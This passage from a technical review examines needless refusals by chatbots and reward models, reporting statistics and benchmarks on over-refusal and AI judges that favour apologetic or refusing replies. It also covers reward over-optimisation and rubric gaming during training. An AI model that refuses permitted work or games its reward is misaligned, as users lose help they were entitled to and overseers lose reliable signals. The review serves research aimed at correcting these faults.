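| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

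Partial compliance did best of the four on every measure. Explaining a refusal also helped, most of all with how open the chatbot seemed about its decision.

User ratings cannot be the only standard, however. Participants preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious, and they based their ethical judgements much more on the reply than on the motive. The reply's strategy explained about 22% of the variation in ethical appropriateness, while the motive explained 0.04%. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about when to refuse. The result may not extend to dangerous requests, since the researchers worded the questions neutrally and screened the replies for harmful content. They also could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

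The researchers then scored the five strategies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. They used the QueryShift questions and 440 questions from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Each question appeared in three versions, with no motive, a harmless motive or a malicious motive.

On QueryShift, most of the reward models shifted from full and partial compliance towards direct and explained refusals when the motive was malicious. But they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal strategies, whatever the motive. On CASE-Bench, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first even for malicious motives, while the others ranked it lower. A developer who switches from one popular reward model to another could therefore get a very different policy.

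A low rank for partial compliance does not always indicate a bias towards refusing. GPT-4o was instructed to make these replies deliberately vague, and a reward model should mark down a vague reply to a question like "How do vaccines work?", which was in the user study. Ranking that reply below a flat refusal is harder to defend when the user's motive is harmless. The instructions also did not ask for replies of equal length, so length may have affected some of the rankings.

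### Refusals in reward-model benchmarks

Public benchmarks offer ready-made comparisons, but some cannot detect needless refusals. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) includes 740 safety pairs. The refusal is the correct choice in 490 of them, and the answer is correct in the other 250, which come from XSTest. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would get 66% of the pairs right.

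The benchmark's results show why the average is a poor guide. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three models ranked correctly.

| Model | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 58% of the harmless questions, yet it had a much higher safety average than UltraRM-13B, which had the opposite fault of preferring answers to harmful questions. Qwen is a chatbot, but Lambert and colleagues could score it as a reward model because direct preference optimisation gives a policy an implicit reward. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports separate results for safety prompts that a model should answer and those it should refuse.

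RewardBench 2 is harder in most respects but is a weaker test for a bias towards refusing. Each of its 450 safety prompts has one correct reply, which declines the request, and three wrong ones, which comply, so a reward model that always put the refusal first would score 100%. The top model on the benchmark scored 96.7% on safety, but that score doesn't show whether it also favours needless refusals. The benchmark does test for off-topic replies, with 495 "Focus" prompts in which the reward model has to prefer a relevant answer to three that miss the question.

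Both versions remain in use, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares methods for instructing AI judges. A developer who uses the newer benchmark should add the 250 harmless questions from the older one. More prompts are needed as well, because by the calculation above, 250 pairs would reveal a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% only a little more than half the time. Malik and colleagues also suspect that some developers tuned their reward models to the older benchmark, because the two benchmarks' scores agree less well for other developers' models than for the team's own.

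A good benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy either. Malik and colleagues trained a policy from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with a reward model built on Tulu raised the average to 60.2, although that reward model scored only 49.8 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on Llama and raised the average only to 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the mismatch between the Llama reward model and the Tulu policy. The nine tasks did not specifically measure needless refusals, but the result is a good reason to include replies from the starting policy in the test.

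### AI judges and apologetic wording

Developers often use a language model to judge which reply is better, either to label training data or to check a reward model. If the judge favours refusals, the test can miss the same bias in the reward model.

Pasch measured this bias with 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users were the judges, 31% when GPT-4o was and 27% when Llama 3 70B was. Users declared more ties, which explains part of the gap. Without ties, ethical refusals won 16 comparisons for every 100 they lost with users, 62 with GPT-4o and 46 with Llama. The ratios were much closer for refusals that cited a technical limit, which won 35 for every 100 lost with users, 45 with GPT-4o and 37 with Llama.

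Both judges still preferred ordinary answers to ethical refusals overall, so they were biased towards refusing only in comparison with users. The study does not show that the users were right, because it did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Pasch takes no position on how often the chatbots should have refused.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives clearer evidence of a fault. The researchers put an apology for being unable to respond at the start of replies to safety-related prompts, and left the rest of each reply unchanged, including any harmful content. They then asked 11 language models which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without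 the apology by 49 points.

The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Agreement with human raters did not predict which judges were less affected by the apology, so a developer needs to test for both. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

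Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also took the majority vote of three judges with different biases. This reduced the effect of apologies but did not eliminate it. They suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. The order in which a judge sees two replies can matter even more than an apology, so each comparison should run in both orders.

The same experiment works on a reward model. The developer scores a full answer with and without an apologetic opening. If the opening raises the score, the increase is a reward for tone alone.

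Detailed instructions may reduce a judge's bias, but they can also make a test for that bias too easy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives judges one set of instructions for XSTest prompts that require a refusal and another for those that require an answer. The second set tells the judge to penalise unnecessary refusals. A judge that does well with these instructions may still favour refusals when it has to decide for itself whether a prompt requires one.

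### Searching for faults automatically

Hand-written tests find only the faults that their writers think of. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to search for replies that the model misjudges.

To find bad replies with high scores, the method starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad replies. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). REFORM picks the token $v$ that maximises

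$$r(x, y_{<i}\,v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far, $\pi^-$ is the model trained on reversed preferences, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. If the finished reply scores higher than the good reply in the original data, the search has found a fault. A similar search starts from a well-behaved model and looks for good replies with low scores.

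Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two 7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a public safety dataset. REFORM found more good replies with wrongly low scores than random edits or prompting a language model to change particular features did. It did about as well as those methods at finding bad replies with wrongly high scores.

These experiments did not test for needless refusals. A developer could adapt the search by replacing the model trained on reversed preferences with one that refuses or evades harmless questions. People would still need to check the results, because such a model's replies are not always bad. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini for this check, but an AI judge that favours refusals could wrongly approve some refusals.

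### What to monitor during training

A reward model can pass these tests and still fail during training, because the policy may find kinds of reply that the test set did not contain. The developer should therefore have the policy answer a fixed set of new harmful and harmless prompts at regular intervals and record the refusal rate for each group. The developer usually wants refusals to rise only on harmful prompts. If they rise on harmless prompts too, the reward probably favours refusing in general. It is best to catch this early, since a policy that almost always refuses gives the algorithm few answers to learn from.

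A program can count most refusals with little computation. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) first searches each reply for refusal phrases. It counts a short reply with such a phrase as a refusal and a substantial reply without one as compliance. If a long reply contains a refusal phrase, a language model classifies it. This method counts an evasive answer as compliance when it contains no refusal phrase, so a sample of the replies counted as compliance needs checking. A developer could check them with a judge like that of Li and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.5 their coding rules and 25 worked examples. Its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to high, depending on the feature.

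The second thing to monitor is the gap between the scores of the training reward model and a held-out one that is never used to train the policy. The developer should train the held-out model on different preference data and, if possible, start from a different language model. The developer normalises both models' scores using replies from the starting policy, then tracks how far each average rises. Some gap is normal, because the policy is trained to score well on only one of the models. If the training model's score keeps rising while the held-out model's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably over-optimising, as in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

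A held-out reward model cannot reveal a bias that the training reward model shares. If both score refusals too highly, both scores will rise as the policy refuses more. Such shared biases are plausible, because several reward models tested by Zheng and colleagues scored partial compliance too low. Measuring the refusal rate on harmless prompts can expose the bias even when the two models' scores agree.

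## Correcting the labels or adding rules to the reward

If a reward model overrates refusals, a developer can correct the preference labels and retrain the model, or keep the model and supplement its score with written rules during reinforcement learning.

With better labels, a reward model can learn qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as tact. Better labels also correct the reward model itself, which improves every later use of it. But collecting them is slow, and a developer often can't tell whether they worked until the policy has finished training. Rules apply to every response as soon as the developer writes them, but they only cover properties that a grader can recognise. Anthropic's best-known work on evasive answers changed the labels, while OpenAI's added rules.

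### AI labels in place of human ones

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to discuss controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after a user made an objectionable request. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced all those for harm with comparisons by a language model. That model followed 16 written principles, which the paper calls a constitution.

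The method starts with a helpful-only model, which answers prompts designed to provoke harm. The researchers have the model criticise its own answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. They repeat this to get four revisions per prompt and fine-tune a pretrained model on the results. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and the revisions were rarely evasive. The fine-tuned model therefore seldom gave evasive replies when reinforcement learning began, so training had few to amplify.

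Next, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a second language model chooses between them under one of the principles. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The second model's probabilities become the label, so if it gives the first response a probability of 70%, the label is 0.7 instead of 1. The researchers produced 182,831 harm comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF.

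Bai and colleagues found that the resulting policy was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Crowdworkers also rated it more harmless than a policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, but this rating depends partly on their instructions. Raters in the earlier work simply chose the less harmful response, while these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

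The paper reports the ratings as Elo scores, in which only differences have meaning. A model that wins a share $w$ of its comparisons with another model scores $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$ points higher. Suppose an evasive model and a more forthcoming one answer the same 100 prompts. On 20 of them the forthcoming model writes something harmful, and on the other 80 both responses are harmless. Raters who consider only harm will split those 80 about evenly, so the evasive model wins 60 comparisons and leads by 70 points. Under the new instruction, the forthcoming model wins all 80 and leads by 241 points in "harmlessness", even though the responses are the same and it is the only model that wrote anything harmful.

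The published scores show signs of this effect. The helpful-only policy and the policy trained on human harm labels are much closer in harmlessness than they were in Anthropic's earlier paper. The harm-label policy's harmlessness score falls late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness, but its score on a separate measure of absolute harmfulness, from 0 to 4, keeps improving. The researchers had also switched suppliers of crowdworkers, so the instruction may not explain the whole change.

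The experiment doesn't establish that AI labels are better than human ones. The human harm labels date from when raters judged harm alone, whereas some of the AI's principles discouraged over-reaction. Human raters with similar instructions might have done as well. A developer whose labels reward evasion should probably try new instructions before replacing the raters, especially since Pasch found that some language models favour ethical refusals more than users do. Bai and colleagues wrote 217 difficult comparisons to test how well models can label, some of which paired an evasive response with a helpful and harmless one.

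Too much training on the AI labels made some responses to harmful prompts overly harsh and added stock reassurance to others, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles instead of one.

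The researchers also got better results with softer labels, which they made by clamping the labelling model's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. When that model reasoned before choosing, its unclamped probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits a label of $p$ exactly when the two scores differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 points for a label of 99% but only 0.4 for a label of 60%. Smaller gaps reward the policy less for exaggerating whatever the labels favour, which could explain the improvement. Clamping doesn't change which response scores higher, so it can't correct labels that favour the wrong one.

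### Examples without a stock refusal

A developer can also change what a good refusal looks like. *Refuse without Refusal* tests this with supervised fine-tuning on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. The researchers rewrote each safety reply to contain a stock statement of refusal, a reason for refusing, or both. They also tried reasons that named the specific request, such as counterfeiting money, instead of phrases like "this kind of behavior".

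Putting reason-only examples in the prompt made Llama 3.1 less likely to refuse harmless questions, even without any training. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version had a similar effect. In the table, OKTest, like XSTest, is a set of harmless questions, and the last two columns show results on sets of harmful requests.

| Safety replies in the training data | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench complied | MaliciousInstruct complied |
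|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The stock statement does the most harm at the start of a reply, and moving it to the end raised the XSTest figure from 39% to 60%. The statement's meaning is only part of the problem, because opening every reason with "Thank you for asking!" also lowered the figure, from 71% to 44%. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one, the figure was 55%. The researchers conclude that a fixed opening encourages the model to associate refusing with surface features of the request.

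The researchers tested this by adding the statement only to replies whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The answer rate for questions with "drug", "kill" or "steal" changed by at most two percentage points. The model answered fewer questions with "money" whichever word the researchers chose, so the effect was not entirely limited to questions containing the chosen word.

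The change also slightly reduces safety. Llama's compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%, and Mistral 7B's reached 8% on the same set when the reasons named the request. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety training, reason-only replies did about as well as replies with both parts. The study involved no reward models, but developers often use the same ideal replies for fine-tuning and as the preferred replies in comparisons. A developer who removes the stock statement also needs a better way to count refusals, since a search for "I can't help" will miss them.

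### How Rule Based Rewards work

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards add a correction to the reward model's score. Mu and colleagues trained the reward model on helpfulness alone in their main experiments, and the rules provided the safety signal.

First, an automatic system sorts the prompts into those that call for a firm refusal, those that call for a sympathetic one (mainly about self-harm) and those that the policy should answer. Human labellers agreed with the system on 85% of the prompts it sorted as safe to answer and 90% of those it sorted for firm refusal. If the system mistook the cleaning question for a request for criminal advice, the rules would reward reply C.

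The researchers then write 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, including "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" and "provides a complete and accurate response". Mu and colleagues found that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy.

A grader model reads the prompt, the response, one proposition and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no. Its probabilities for the two words give an estimate of how likely the proposition is to be true. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions by hand on 518 labelled responses. They used a helpful-only model as the grader because it was more precise at recognising disallowed content.

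Ranking rules combine the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. For a prompt that should be answered, the ideal response is a complete answer rather than a refusal. For a prompt that calls for a firm refusal, the ideal response contains only a short apology and a statement of inability. *Refuse without Refusal* found this kind of stock statement harmful in training examples. The rules may offset the harm, because they also penalise the policy each time it refuses a harmless prompt.

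The grader's probabilities and the class probabilities, written $\phi_i(x,y)$, are the features of the response. The total reward adds a weighted sum of them to the reward model's score $r(x,y)$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

To choose the weights, a language model writes four responses of known quality to each prompt, such as an ideal one, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one. The fitting procedure then minimises the average hinge loss over pairs in which $y_+$ should rank above $y_-$:

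$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \operatorname{average}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_-) - R(x,y_+)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher, and otherwise it equals the shortfall from that margin. Each response type has only 18 to 23 features, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop and about 300 prompts per type are enough. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer can check how often a flawed response still outranks the ideal one on new examples.

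Take the cleaning question again, and suppose the reward model gives the refusal C a score of 2.0 and the full answer A a score of 1.2. For simplicity, use two features: the probability that the response refuses and the probability that it answers fully. The grader gives C 0.98 and 0.02, and gives A 0.02 and 0.95. Without rules, the loss for this pair is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + 2.0 - 1.2) = 1.8.$$

Now set the weight for refusing to −1 and the weight for answering fully to +1:

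$$R(A) = 1.2 - 0.02 + 0.95 = 2.13, \qquad R(C) = 2.0 - 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.04.$$

A now leads by 1.09, so the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 + 1.04 - 2.13) = 0$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the corrected scores divide the odds of C over A by about 9, whereas the original scores would have multiplied them by about 5.

These weights are not yet good enough for the other replies. Suppose the reward model scores the vague reply B at 1.5, and the grader estimates a 0.05 probability that B refuses and a 0.30 probability that it answers fully. The table shows the total reward under three choices of weights, with the weight for refusing listed first.

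| Reply | Reward model alone | Weights −2 and 0 | Weights −1 and +1 | Weights −1 and +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 1.20 | 1.16 | 2.13 | 3.08 |
| B (vague advice) | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| C (refusal) | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Penalising refusals alone puts A more than 1 point above C but leaves B on top, so the policy would learn to be vague. Weights of −1 for a refusal and +1 for a full answer put A first, but only 0.38 ahead of B. Doubling the reward for a full answer puts A at least 1 point ahead of both. A developer who fitted the weights only to pairs of answers and refusals would have missed the problem with B.

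### Results of the added rules

OpenAI's human evaluation also covered the model trained with rules, and the judges did not know which model had written each response. Of the 353 prompts, 283 called for an answer and 70 for a refusal.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
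| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Training with the rules gave the highest F1 and avoided most of the needless refusals that came with the human labels. In one of the paper's examples, the policy trained on human labels refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball, while the policy trained with rules answered.

However, the F1 scores overstate how safe the helpful-only model is. Its safety percentage covers all 353 responses, but only 70 prompts called for a refusal. A failure rate of 6.4% is about 22 responses, and if most of them answered prompts from that group of 70, the model complied with nearly a third of the requests it should have refused. On 790 unsafe messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, only 69.3% of the helpful-only model's responses were free of disallowed content, compared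 with 96.0% for the model trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. Training with rules instead of human labels therefore reduced needless refusals but made the model somewhat less safe.

Mu and colleagues also added rules to the reward model they had trained on human safety labels, which still favoured refusals after they corrected its data. The share of harmless prompts answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, which eliminated about two thirds of the needless refusals. They report this as a 16% reduction, meaning percentage points. Safety fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. Adding rules to another over-cautious reward model, trained on outdated safety data, reduced needless refusals by about 10 points and improved safety slightly. A developer can therefore correct a faulty reward model without retraining it, at least when a grader can recognise the fault.

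These last results came from smaller policies and from automated scoring that used the same propositions and grader as the reward. If the grader mistakes an evasive reply for an answer, the policy can get a high reward for that reply, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers used new prompts and converted the grader's probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts, but neither step removes errors shared by the reward and the evaluation. The human evaluation is better evidence, although the judges belonged to the team. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, ranked the three models in the same order on the WildChat messages, with 85.7% for the helpful-only model, 95.2% for the rules and 98.8% for the human labels.

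The model answered 93.7% of harmless prompts with fitted weights and 90.3% with weights that Mu and colleagues set by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten lowered the share to 87.7%. Dropping the reward model's score on safety-related prompts and using only the rules also increased needless refusals slightly. Adding the rules hardly changed scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

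### Small graders and needless refusals

The correction for a pair of responses depends on the difference between their features. If a weak grader gives A and C the same probabilities, the rules add the same amount to both, and C keeps its original lead of 0.8.

OpenAI tested graders of four sizes. With smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but needless refusals rose. The policies trained with small graders mainly learned to refuse, and to do so in good style. The table shows how often the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one, which may explain this.

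| Grader | Prompts to answer | Prompts to refuse firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

With the smallest grader, the reward was fairly reliable about how to refuse, but it was wrong about a third of the time on prompts that the policy should answer. A developer who monitored only safety would have missed these errors.

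A grader can also have high overall accuracy and still be useless. The extra small grader was right 5.6% of the time about whether a response states an inability to comply, and the small grader was right 94.4% of the time. For disallowed content, the figures were 7.4% and 92.5%. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 100%, as it would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. If so, the small grader's 94.4% reflects only how rarely the test responses stated an inability to comply. Developers should measure accuracy separately on responses that refuse and responses that don't.

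### When each method is the better choice

Rules are quicker to correct than human labels. If a grader misjudges a proposition, the developer rewrites the grader's instructions and the change applies to all the data at once. Correcting human labels takes weekly audits and clearer instructions, and sometimes the developer has to discard old labels and collect new ones. The developer may not discover a fault in the labels until reinforcement learning has finished, as happened in OpenAI's failed first run on human data.

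Rules also needed far less human labelling. Tuning the grader took 518 labelled responses, while the human-labelled data had four ratings for each of several thousand prompts. When Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on only 518 human-rated responses, the policy did slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals than it did with rules. This comparison is only rough because different people labelled the two sets.

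Labels are better for qualities that a short list of propositions can't capture, such as whether an essay is coherent. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* recommends using rules for clear requirements and human feedback for the rest. OpenAI had used such rules since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI reduces human oversight and could amplify a grader's biases.

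The training method can also determine whether to correct the labels or add rules. A developer who uses direct preference optimisation has no separate reward to add rules to, so they have to correct the preference pairs. Rules can still help identify pairs in which a needless refusal was preferred to a good answer.

An intermediate option is a reward model that reads written instructions each time it scores a response. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, which paired 150 principles with ranked lists of responses. When they removed the principles from both training and use, its accuracy on their benchmark fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. A developer can change what this model rewards by editing its written instructions, without collecting labels or retraining it.

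Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with a single principle that covered refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones and offering alternatives when refusing. Needless refusals fell only slightly compared with the original model. The clearer improvement was that more refusals of unsafe prompts offered an alternative.

### Criteria for each prompt

OpenAI's propositions are the same for every prompt of a given type. From 2025, researchers increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. A rubric for the cleaning question could require the response to name ammonia and acids as dangers. With a general proposition about "complete" answers, the grader has to know these dangers already.

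Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, usually with a reference answer as a guide. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, had a weight of 0.9. In a second version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This version did best, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over a grader that rated responses without a rubric. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one fixed list of general criteria for all prompts. In one experiment,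 policies scored 35.9% with rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% with rubrics written without them.

Rubrics make it harder for a refusal to score well, since it meets few of the criteria about content. But Gunjal and colleagues worded the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so any response, even a refusal, gets credit for avoiding the mistake. For example, a rubric for the cleaning question might have two essential criteria (naming ammonia and naming acids, worth 1.0 each), one important criterion (what to do if gas forms, worth 0.7) and one pitfall (avoiding unsafe advice, worth 0.9), for a total of 3.6. Refusal C gives no unsafe advice, so it scores 0.9, or 25%. An answer that correctly names ammonia but adds an unsafe tip scores 1.0, or 28%. Adding a pitfall for refusing a harmless question, also worth 0.9, would change the rewards to 20% for the refusal and 42%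 for the answer.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which studies questions about images, avoids rewarding silence by counting only positive criteria towards the score. A response that triggers a pitfall loses its credit for both the answer and the rubric. *CARE* (2026) also uses a veto, setting the whole reward to zero if a response breaks any of its rules against exploiting the rubric. Such a veto removes a weakness of weighted sums that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, where a policy earns points on easy criteria instead of the one that matters.

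Separate penalties can serve the same purpose. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adapts OpenAI's approach to a model that looks up safety rules before it answers. A response to a sensitive prompt earns 0.5 if it is safe and another 1.0 if it complies, so a needless refusal misses the larger reward. The model also loses 0.4 for each faulty lookup, and it gets nothing if it invents a rule and presents it as one it looked up. For AI agents, the rule can concern actions instead of words. One baseline in *RUBAS* (2026) gives no reward on a harmless task unless the agent uses a tool.

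Penalties work only if they describe mistakes the policy makes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria, the policy's score on HealthBench stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the language model writing the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter. The benchmark measures the general quality of medical answers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a penalty for needless refusals.

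One solution is to write penalties for faults as they appear during training. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine the policy's responses, summarise the faults at each step and revise the rubric. The system searched its records of earlier revisions before making new ones. It reversed its own recent changes 75 times across three training runs with these records, and 118 times without them. Such records could help in correcting refusals, because a developer can easily swing between penalising refusals too much and too little.

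Of 1,200 revision steps in these runs, 334 mainly corrected bad behaviour. Needless refusal was the main fault in 63 of those (19%), behind padding and superficial formatting. It was also one of the most persistent faults. Between the first and last fifths of training, the number of steps that mainly corrected it fell from 20 to 5, while the number for sycophancy fell from 17 to 1. These are counts of revisions to the rubric, so they don't measure how often the policy refused. But they suggest that developers should keep checking for needless refusals after the first correction seems to have worked.

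## Gates, products and cost limits

Rewards built from rules and rubrics are mostly sums of their terms. When one term measures helpfulness and another measures safety, a developer can also multiply them, use one as a gate for the other, or maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The formula determines how much reward a harmless but useless reply can get.

The problem is clearest when a model is trained on safety alone. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against an ordinary reward model fitted to safety preferences. The policy began giving stock refusals, and its average score from a separate helpfulness model dropped from −2.65 to −12.23. The standard deviation of those scores also fell, from 3.49 to 1.25, which is consistent with the policy giving much the same reply to every prompt. Some loss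 of helpfulness is appropriate on harmful prompts, but the policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary tasks, also fell, from 5.81 to 5.23.

### Four replies under four formulas

Let $h$ be a reply's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the graders give the four replies to the cleaning question helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and give all of them a safety score of 1. The table compares four rewards:

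- The sum is $h + s$.
- The product is $h \times s$.
- The gate pays $h$ if $s$ is at least 0.5, and otherwise pays nothing.
- The cost penalty is $h - \lambda(1 - s)$, with $\lambda = 2$.

| Reply | Sum | Product | Gate | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B (vague advice) | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C (refusal) | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
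| D (off-topic) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A, wrongly flagged as unsafe | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The sum gives D a full point for saying nothing useful. This does no harm when every reply to the same prompt gets that point, because training compares those replies with each other. It matters when a more useful reply scores lower on safety.

In the last row, the safety grader misclassifies A as dangerous advice, perhaps because it mentions toxic gas, and gives it a safety score of 0.05. Under the sum, A now earns less than D. Under the product, A still earns more than D but less than the refusal, and B earns the most. A policy trained on this reward would learn to give vague replies like B, or to refuse if it rarely wrote such replies.

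The product is more forgiving than the sum when the grader has only mild doubts. Compare an answer of helpfulness $h_A$ and safety $s$ with a completely safe reply of lower helpfulness $h_R$. The answer earns more

$$\text{under the sum when } s > 1 - (h_A - h_R), \qquad \text{under the product when } s > \frac{h_R}{h_A}.$$

The product's threshold is never higher than the sum's. To beat the refusal, A needs a safety score above 0.20 under the sum but only above 0.11 under the product. Under either formula, a safe answer still loses to the refusal if the grader is confident that it is unsafe.

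The formulas also differ on requests that the policy should decline. Suppose someone asks how to gas a neighbour, and the policy gives complete instructions that score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The sum gives them a reward of 1.0, the same as an off-topic remark, while the product gives them 0. However, the product also gives 0 to a curt refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness, so it doesn't favour the refusal over the instructions. A product therefore needs a helpfulness grader that scores good refusals above 0.

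### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completions, a method that multiplies the two scores and gives good refusals this credit. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* to replace training that taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Models trained that way were too sensitive to small changes in wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but flatly refused a more suspiciously worded version that asked for the same details.

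In the new method, one reward model scores safety. A response that follows OpenAI's policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline one gets a score in between. A second reward model scores helpfulness. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering relevant alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores.

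Suppose that a refusal to help gas the neighbour, with advice on settling disputes, scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The product of these scores is 0.6, compared with 0 for the instructions and perhaps 0.1 for a stock refusal. But if a polite redirection of the cleaning question also scored 0.6, reply A would need a safety score above 0.67 to beat it, compared with 0.11 to beat reply C. The helpfulness grader should therefore give redirection much less credit when a full answer would have been safe.

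Besides changing the reward, OpenAI fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples of direct answers, general guidance without operational details, and refusals with alternatives. It also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking advice on a crime to whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of common car-theft methods, for example, but must still decline if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

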